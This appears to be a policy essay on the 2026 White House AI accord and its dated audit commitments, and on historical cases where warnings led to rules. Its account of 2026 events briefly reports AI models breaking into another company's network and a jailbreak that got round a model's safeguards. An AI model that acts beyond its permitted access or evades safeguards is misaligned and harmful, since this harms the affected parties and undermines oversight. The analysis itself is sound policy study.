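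An AI auditor has much less to check against. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer intends to review one in every thousand actions its AI agents take, an auditor could confirm that the system does exactly this, even though it misses nearly everything the agents do wrong.

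The internal team raises similar problems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes four choices a company must make about such a team: which controls it examines, whether its members are employees or outsiders, how often it works, and how much sensitive information it can see. The accord leaves all four to the company, so a team that only reads a summary once a year might satisfy it.

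The accord also treats the six companies alike, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and OpenAI mainly sells access to models. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 promises for the same reason and recommended different commitments for companies with different roles.

### From September to December

The accord had no dates when Trump signed it. He spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the companies, and on 4 October he announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It had also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

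On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the White House published five commitments with dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
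| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | What the plan must contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal requirements for those controls | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee to check whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee is dissatisfied |

The commitments are still voluntary. The dates are also in a slightly odd order, because each company hires its auditor a month before the minimum requirements are due. That could help if experienced auditors get to comment on the requirements, but a company could also choose an auditor who seems unlikely to object to them.

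### Whether the dates matter

A supporter of general commitments can make a good case from this. The signers agreed on an aim in September and had dated tasks 65 days later, whereas governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. The promises of 2023 were never given dates. Brooks asked who would have to do what differently, and six named companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026 if they don't already have one. He also asked how the change would make the world safer, and that still depends on what the auditors can do.

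Critics doubt that the companies have given up any control. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

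Both wrote in October, before there were any dates. The dates don't resolve Wheeler's objection, because they set when a company must have an auditor but don't specify what the auditor must be allowed to find out. By January anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name, but it will be much harder to learn whether the auditor saw the company's most capable unreleased models, or what it thought of them.

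On disclosure, the accord is a step back from 2023, when signers promised to publish the results of their safety tests. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' reports, which go to the board. Researchers who repeated Wang and colleagues' study for the new accord could count teams, auditors and meetings, but might be unable to score what the teams and auditors found. The easiest improvement would be to publish a summary of each audit, including what the auditor asked to see and didn't get.

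The accord might also make a law less likely. Its signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. That is much weaker than the Biden administration's 2023 statement that AI would require new laws, and even that led to no federal statute. On the day he signed, Trump said he would never stifle the technology. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord will have reassured people without giving them much protection, as Murray Edelman would have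 predicted.

But legislators can also base laws on companies' promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and by the end of 2025 both the EU's code and SB 53 called for them. By then legislators could see that companies were able to write such documents, so a company could hardly claim that the requirement was impossible. If the six signers have working auditors by the spring of 2027, they will find it harder to argue that compulsory audits would ruin them. This may be the accord's most useful effect, though it depends on legislators who want to act.

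The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is even looser. The Next Web reported that six countries, among them France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers are in roughly the same position as the accord's were in September, except that they include governments from several countries, which will find it harder to agree on dates. The alerts could still be useful, because a flaw that one company finds in its own agents may well exist in another's.

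## Whether warnings produced rules before harm in earlier technologies

Musk told the governors in 2017 that governments normally regulate only after a lot of bad things have happened. Political scientists who study when governments act would mostly agree, but their theories give warnings a larger role than he did. In a few cases involving earlier technologies, rules came before serious harm. In others, campaigners already had a bill ready when a disaster happened.

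### Why governments act when they do

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: the problems people worry about, the solutions experts have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. The streams mostly move independently. A new law becomes possible when they come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a *policy window*. Between windows, specialists criticise and revise one another's proposals, which he called "softening up". In his theory, a warning can therefore lead to a law without a disaster, for example after an election. A warning that fails for years may also leave a bill that somebody can use later.

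Fehsenfeld (2021), in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy*, applied Kingdon's theory to four attempts to get the US Congress to act on long-term problems. The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously because voters were demanding it. A 2009 bill to limit greenhouse gases failed because voters ranked climate change near the bottom of their concerns, even though surveys showed that most wanted action on it. Four cases can't establish much, but they suggest that a warning has to make people care a lot about a problem, which is harder than getting them to agree that it needs action.

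Thomas Birkland studied the sudden disasters that often open these windows. He defines a potential focusing event as a rare event that causes harm or reveals a possible future harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, argue that COVID-19 doesn't fit this definition because it developed over weeks and experts had expected something like it. Slow dangers usually get attention through statistics that gradually get worse. People who warn of a harm that hasn't begun are at a disadvantage because they have neither a disaster nor statistics to point to. Statistics that worsen fast enough can have much the same effect as a disaster, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. But disasters themselves quite often fail to produce new rules. School shootings in the United States, for example, get enormous attention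 and seldom change the law.

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage *issue-attention cycle*. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem and expects a quick solution, realises how much a solution would cost, gradually loses interest, and moves on to something else. A warning without a disaster may never get past the first stage. If it does, its supporters have only a short time to act before public interest fades.

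However, the agencies and programmes that governments create during the burst of attention usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They counted agencies created, replaced or abolished, which is only a rough measure of policy. Still, the result suggests that people who briefly win public attention should use it to set up an institution.

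### Gene splicing

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University who was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack worried that its genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure the work was safe, so he put it off.

Other researchers soon made it much easier to combine DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself. The technique had not hurt anybody, and nobody knew whether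 it could. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls that many scientists were dismayed but all of them observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how lawyers spent an evening telling them about negligence claims and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. This made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted, with four or five against, to resume most of the work with safeguards. A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted their statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

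The guidelines were specific. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that they set a required level of physical containment for each type of experiment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, while P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines weren't law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

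Berg concluded in 2004 that the scientists who saw no danger had been right. By then researchers had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. So the best-known case of scientists acting before harm was probably a false alarm, though those who acted had no way to know that in 1974.

How much the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines hindered research depended largely on how quickly officials could relax them, and officials were slow. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed changing within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain could cause an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for revision, and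 the guidelines stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that this version suggested putting the burden of proof on people who wanted special precautions.

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. If Congress had passed one of the twelve bills, scientists might have had to wait for it to amend the law. Making an early rule about an uncertain danger easy to loosen is therefore at least as important as getting the first version right.

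The guidelines may also have led one company to a safer method. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Genentech, a new company, wanted bacteria to make human insulin. Work with the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so in 1977 Genentech arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines didn't cover. This loophole was fairly harmless because the guidelines mainly aimed to keep unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA out of live bacteria, and an artificial gene contained none.

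### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that governments declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether anyone was likely to make these weapons and what they would do to people. The experts concluded that the lasers would be easy to carry and would spread quickly, but governments still showed little interest.

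The chance to make a rule on laser weapons came from public anger about landmines. That anger led governments to call a conference to revise the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework agreement that allows members to add a new protocol for each type of weapon. Sweden pressed hard to get lasers onto the agenda. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol on lasers.

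That spring a Chinese company offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these discouraging developments helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the weapons as a distant possibility. The leaflet in effect served as a focusing event, even though it involved no victims.

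Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser weapon programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense in July. On 1 September the Pentagon reversed its policy. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons on 13 October, and it took effect in July 1998. The Pentagon also cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, after spending $23 million of a planned $40 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

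Governments banned blinding laser weapons before they were mass-produced, though a laser may already have injured someone. *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998) reports that the Red Cross called this the first time since 1868 that governments had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield. But *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the Red Cross believed a laser had blinded an American soldier during the 1991 Gulf War.

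Brooks could use the ban on blinding lasers to support his demand for explicit rules. The law of war already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether that covered these lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the ban as a model for one on autonomous weapons, quotes Sweden's argument in 1994 that "a general principle does not suffice" to settle whether a new weapon is legal. The Red Cross wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments refused, but they accepted the much narrower *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and exempts accidental blindness from lasers with other legitimate military uses.

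Armies gave up little by agreeing to the ban on blinding lasers, since they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The narrow wording also did not cover lasers that are supposed to dazzle people only temporarily. The day before the ban took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that some of these might be blinding weapons in disguise.

### Pesticides and cars

Two famous warnings of the 1960s came after the harm had begun. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962, after American farmers and towns had been spraying the insecticide DDT for about 17 years. She described robins dying on a university campus in Michigan after workers sprayed the elm trees. Earthworms had eaten the poisoned leaves that fell, and the robins had eaten the worms.

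The danger was concrete, and the obvious remedy was to spray less, but the ban on DDT took ten years. President Kennedy's science advisers agreed with much of Carson's case in 1963. Scientists and lawyers then fought DDT in state hearings and the courts, and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. After seven months of hearings, an EPA examiner concluded that most uses of DDT should continue. William Ruckelshaus, who led the agency, overruled him and banned almost all of them in June 1972.

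By then American farmers had already cut their use of DDT from almost 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and other insecticides were available. As with CFCs, the ban became easier to impose as the product lost value. The American ban still allowed companies to export DDT and officials to use it against disease, though some critics blame Carson for later deaths from malaria.

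Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had much faster success with cars. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November 1965, when crashes were killing almost 50,000 Americans a year. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash but chose to spend the money on styling instead. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing because the company had hired private detectives to investigate him. President Johnson signed a vehicle safety law that September, just over nine months after the book appeared, and no senator had voted against it.

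No single crash prompted the law, but the scandal about the detectives gave the press someone to blame, and people already knew somebody who had died on the road. Engineers had already designed seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash, and the government had begun to require such equipment in the cars it bought. The law didn't list this equipment. Congress told officials to base their first rules on existing technical standards and to issue them by 31 January 1967, which they did. The law was general but got its details quickly, partly because other people had already written most of them.

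Nader was probably wrong about his most famous example, the Chevrolet Corvair. He devoted his first chapter to the car, which he said was prone to go out of control, but government tests in 1972 found that it handled about as well as similar cars of its time. Seat belts protect people in any car, though, so their value didn't depend on his being right about the Corvair.

### Drug laws that waited for a disaster

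American drug law is the clearest example of warnings leading to a bill that passed only after a disaster. In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to replace a weak 1906 law, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that June. To win support, the FDA assembled an exhibition of dangerous products, which reporters called the Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Makers of medicines and cosmetics fought the bill, and it stalled for years.

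In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked only the mixture's taste, smell and appearance. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required the company to test it for safety. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

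President Roosevelt signed a new law on 25 June 1938. Its most important new requirement, which Copeland's original bill had not included, was that companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The warning campaign had prepared a bill and a group of supporters, but legislators added this requirement only after the deaths it would have prevented.

The next major reform followed a similar path. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. By the summer of 1962 his bill was in serious trouble. Then, on 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. In Europe and elsewhere, thousands of women who took it in pregnancy had given birth to children with severely deformed limbs. President Kennedy signed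 the bill into law 87 days after the *Post*'s report.

The law's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Congress also strengthened the FDA's powers over safety, but dropped the measures on prices and patents that Kefauver cared about most. After a disaster, legislators tend to pass whatever bill is available, even though it may address a different problem.

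But Kelsey could hold thalidomide back only because the 1938 law required the company to satisfy the FDA that the drug was safe. She kept telling the company that its evidence was inadequate, though she didn't know about the deformities when she started. Congress had acted too late for the people who took the elixir, but the law's general requirement to show safety was early enough to protect Americans from a later harm that nobody had predicted.

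### The year 2000 problem

Programmers used to save memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might take the year 2000 for 1900. A program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from 00 would calculate a 40-year-old's age as minus 60. Some programmers had noticed the problem decades earlier, but a 1993 article by the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager did much to make managers worry about it. People knew when the failures would come and how to prevent them, though finding and fixing the dates in each program was tedious.

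In October 1998 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits if they shared information about the year 2000 computer problem and their repairs. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One failure was discovered later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated women's ages, giving more than 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

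The New Year of 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that many organisations could safely have waited to see what broke and then fixed it. But countries that spent little often relied less on computers, and could use software that American companies had already repaired.

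Engineers could test for the date fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000, and many systems failed these tests before their owners fixed them. So the fault was real, though much of the spending on less important systems may have been wasted. Tests like these are the best way to tell a successful warning from a needless one, because they show what would have happened without the repair.

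### How long each warning took

| Case | Prominent warning | Harm | Rule | Time from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and colleagues, July 1974 | None documented | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 1 year 11 months |
| Blinding lasers | Sweden and Switzerland, 1986 | One reported injury in 1991 | Protocol, October 1995 | About 9 years |
| DDT | Carson, June 1962 | Already under way | US ban on most uses, June 1972 | 10 years |
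| Car safety | Nader, November 1965 | Already under way | US law, September 1966 | 9 months |
| Drug safety | FDA and Copeland, June 1933 | Mass poisoning in autumn 1937 | US law, June 1938 | 5 years |
| Proof that drugs work | Kefauver, December 1959 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad, until 1962 | US law, October 1962 | 2 years 10 months |
| Year 2000 problem | De Jager, September 1993 | Minor failures in 2000 | US law on sharing information, October 1998 | 5 years 1 month |

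These times depend heavily on which warning you count from. Doctors had been asking for safer cars for years before Nader's book, and Pollack telephoned Berg three years before the letter in *Science*. The rules are also very different. The NIH could withhold a grant, while the 1998 law on computers mainly encouraged companies to talk to each other.

Even so, warnings sometimes produced rules before a disaster, so Musk's description of how governments normally act isn't always right. Starting early didn't guarantee a quick result. The two fastest rules, on cars and recombinant DNA, came when engineers or scientists already knew what to require. Rules on DDT and laser weapons took longer, even though remedies were available, because farmers and manufacturers resisted action on DDT and most governments didn't yet believe laser weapons were real.

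### Which warnings people remember

The seven cases are a poor sample because they are all famous. People write books about disasters that somebody predicted and campaigns that changed the law, but rarely about ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong.

Suppose experts issue 200 warnings about new technologies, of which 40 are right. Governments act on 10 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, and ignore the rest. Of the 182 ignored warnings, 30 are followed by disasters, or about 16%. Years later people remember the 30 disasters but not the other 152 warnings, so it looks as if ignoring a warning almost always ends badly.

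The 18 warnings that governments acted on are misleading in a different way, because serious harm would be absent whether the rules prevented it or the warnings were wrong. Supporters of early action can therefore count all 18 cases as successes, and opponents can count them as false alarms.

Supporters of early rules can therefore cite blinding lasers and the ozone layer, while opponents can cite recombinant DNA and the year 2000 problem. Supporters can also cite recombinant DNA, since the scientists behaved responsibly, though they were probably wrong about the danger. *The Prophylactic Presidency*, a 1978 essay by Sanford Weiner and Aaron Wildavsky, also challenges supporters, arguing that the evils that actually appear are limited but "the nightmares that might occur are potentially limitless", and that a government that tried to prevent all of them would exhaust itself.

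Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms doesn't show how often warnings deserve a rule, because they started from cases that critics had chosen. A fairer study would pick a year, such as 1975, list every technological danger that scientific academies and government advisers warned about that year, including those now forgotten, and follow each one to the present. Until somebody does this, famous cases can show only how particular warnings led to rules.

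### How AI differs from these cases

Much more money depends on AI than depended on gene splicing in 1975. Genentech raised $100,000 from investors when it started in 1976, whereas Anthropic talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Berg thought Asilomar worked because scientists raised the alarm themselves, even though this set back their own research somewhat, and agreed on a plan before anyone organised strong opposition. He doubted that a similar conference would succeed where large economic interests were involved. But the car industry was also rich and powerful in 1966, and it lost within a year. Commercial stakes make early rules harder to pass, mainly when the public isn't paying attention.

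AI also differs in how many people have to agree, though this difference is more complicated. Few companies can build the most capable AI models, which should make them easier to regulate than DDT, which had a great many users. But in 1976 the NIH could set rules for most American gene-splicing laboratories through their grants, and Congress could set rules for every carmaker that wanted to sell in the United States. No single government or funder has that kind of power over both American and Chinese AI developers. Once a developer lets people download a model, many more people can modify it, and an agreement made at a conference would not involve most of them.

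The greatest difference may be how well people understand the remedy. For some AI dangers, it is fairly clear. Companies can protect a model's weights from thieves and test whether the model can hack into computers, much as engineers could test a program by setting its clock forward. For the loss of control that Musk worried about, there is no known remedy comparable to the seat belt. The scientists at Asilomar didn't know whether their experiments were dangerous either, but they could borrow airlocks and protective clothing from laboratories that had spent years handling deadly germs.

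## Whether warnings about AI have moved policy

In March 2023 AI researchers and executives asked for the kind of pause that Paul Berg had asked biologists for in 1974. Their open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who registered his own AI company, xAI, in the month the letter was published. Biologists had observed Berg's pause, but no leading AI company announced one and no government imposed one.

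The letter's request was not met, but the letter could still have changed what governments worked on, and a good deal happened over the following months.

### After the warnings of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By early November Biden had issued his executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed at Bletchley Park in England that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States had also announced institutes to test models.

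Some of this was under way before the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that a new agency should license the most capable models. In April Britain had set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have got politicians interested in AI even without the statement.

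The warnings probably had more effect on which dangers governments discussed. Britain's white paper on AI, published in March 2023, was mostly about letting existing regulators handle the technology without burdening industry. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the Bletchley summit. The private meeting may have mattered more than the public letters, but people outside the government can't easily tell. In the United States, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI.

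The two institutes outlasted the enthusiasm that created them. In 2025 Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still had staff who knew how to test models when governments became worried again in 2026. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that agencies tend to survive the burst of attention that produces them. This surviving expertise may be the most useful thing the 2023 warnings helped to bring about.

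### The veto in California

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to turning the warnings into binding law. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it even though it would have applied to his company xAI.

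In his veto message, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it was based on too little evidence about how AI was developing.

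SB 53, which the governor signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so size was probably not his main objection. The main difference is that SB 53 drops the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. So he accepted the warning and signed a law that made companies disclose their precautions, but he rejected one that set how careful they had to be. Companies had lobbied hard against the stricter bill, and he pointed out in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

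Still, SB 53 probably would not exist without SB 1047. The veto led to the expert report, which led to the new bill. This pattern, in which a failed proposal makes a milder version easier to pass, is consistent with Kingdon's account of policymaking.

### A call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Hinton and Prince Harry, as well as Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, and Steve Bannon, who had worked for Trump.

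This statement met Brooks's demand better than the 2023 sentence had, because it identified something that companies must not do. But a developer would still need to know when a model becomes superintelligent, and the statement included no test for that.

No government adopted the ban, but by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The statement may have made his position more respectable, but he was already worried about AI's effect on workers, so he might have reached that position anyway.

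### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics think these statements do harm even when they don't change policy, because people who worry about extinction will pay less attention to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. If so, a successful warning about extinction could weaken support for rules on present harms, which are easier to write.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people from the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

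Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, at least as it applies to ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, while the critics are mostly worried about years of news coverage. To test that, researchers would have to count hearings, budgets and bills.

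### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they are uneasy about AI, but how uneasy depends on the question.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% would keep the rules |
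| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | Most adults think it is too fast |

Gallup's question is the most useful for legislators because it includes a trade-off. AP-NORC's *Most Adults Think AI Is Developing Too Fast* shows that many people would like a slower pace, but they may not want the government to enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. The institute was also campaigning for a ban.

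None of these questions shows whether anyone would change their vote. Gallup also regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 hardly any mentioned AI. Congress could therefore ignore a large majority without much risk, as it did over climate change in 2009.

As a political issue, AI seems to win votes mainly when it affects people's bills, jobs or children. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres also came up. Earlier that year the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the opposition came from people who wanted to protect children and musicians, and from states that wanted to keep their powers.

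By 2026 some candidates thought AI mattered to voters. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reported that Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had made it a defining issue of his campaign for re-election. But Virginia has many data centres, and the debate there was about those and jobs, so voters could have backed Warner without supporting the testing of frontier models.

Opponents of regulation are few, but they care a great deal about it and have money. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investors at a16z and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A legislator may reasonably conclude that angering donors by passing an AI law is a bigger political risk than disappointing voters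 by not passing one.

### What happened in 2026

Until 2026 people who warned about frontier AI mostly had to ask others to imagine the danger. That changed in the spring and summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which finds thousands of unknown software flaws | |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on government review of models before release | No |
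| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Yes, until 30 June |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's network | |
| 16 September | An objection blocks Senator Kennedy's "kill switch" bill | It would have been |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| By 1 October | An objection blocks an AI safety bill of Warner's | No law resulted |

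### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration had come into office opposed to this kind of review. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that worries about Mythos directly helped speed up the June 2026 order. The administration had agreed in May to assess models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, so officials were already moving toward such reviews.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, required the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government and the company would choose together. The order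 also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The affected companies had a lot of influence on these terms. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited top AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it. PPC Land attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including from David Sacks.

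A voluntary review may still put some pressure on companies. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers that staying out of the review could hurt their chances of winning government contracts. That gives OpenAI a reason to take part, but it doesn't give one to a developer in China, or to a developer that releases its model for free and doesn't want federal work.

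Mythos probably moved the administration more than the open letters had because officials and software companies could check what it did. If a model reports a flaw in an operating system, an engineer can check the code for it, but nobody can check a prediction of extinction that way. The government still acted before serious harm, since it was responding to what a model could do rather than to an attack.

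Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter of 4 August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They wrote that the national security concern behind the restriction was later described as a narrow *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They asked how such restrictions fitted with an order that said it did not make clearance compulsory, and wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law.

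### A framework that nobody could read

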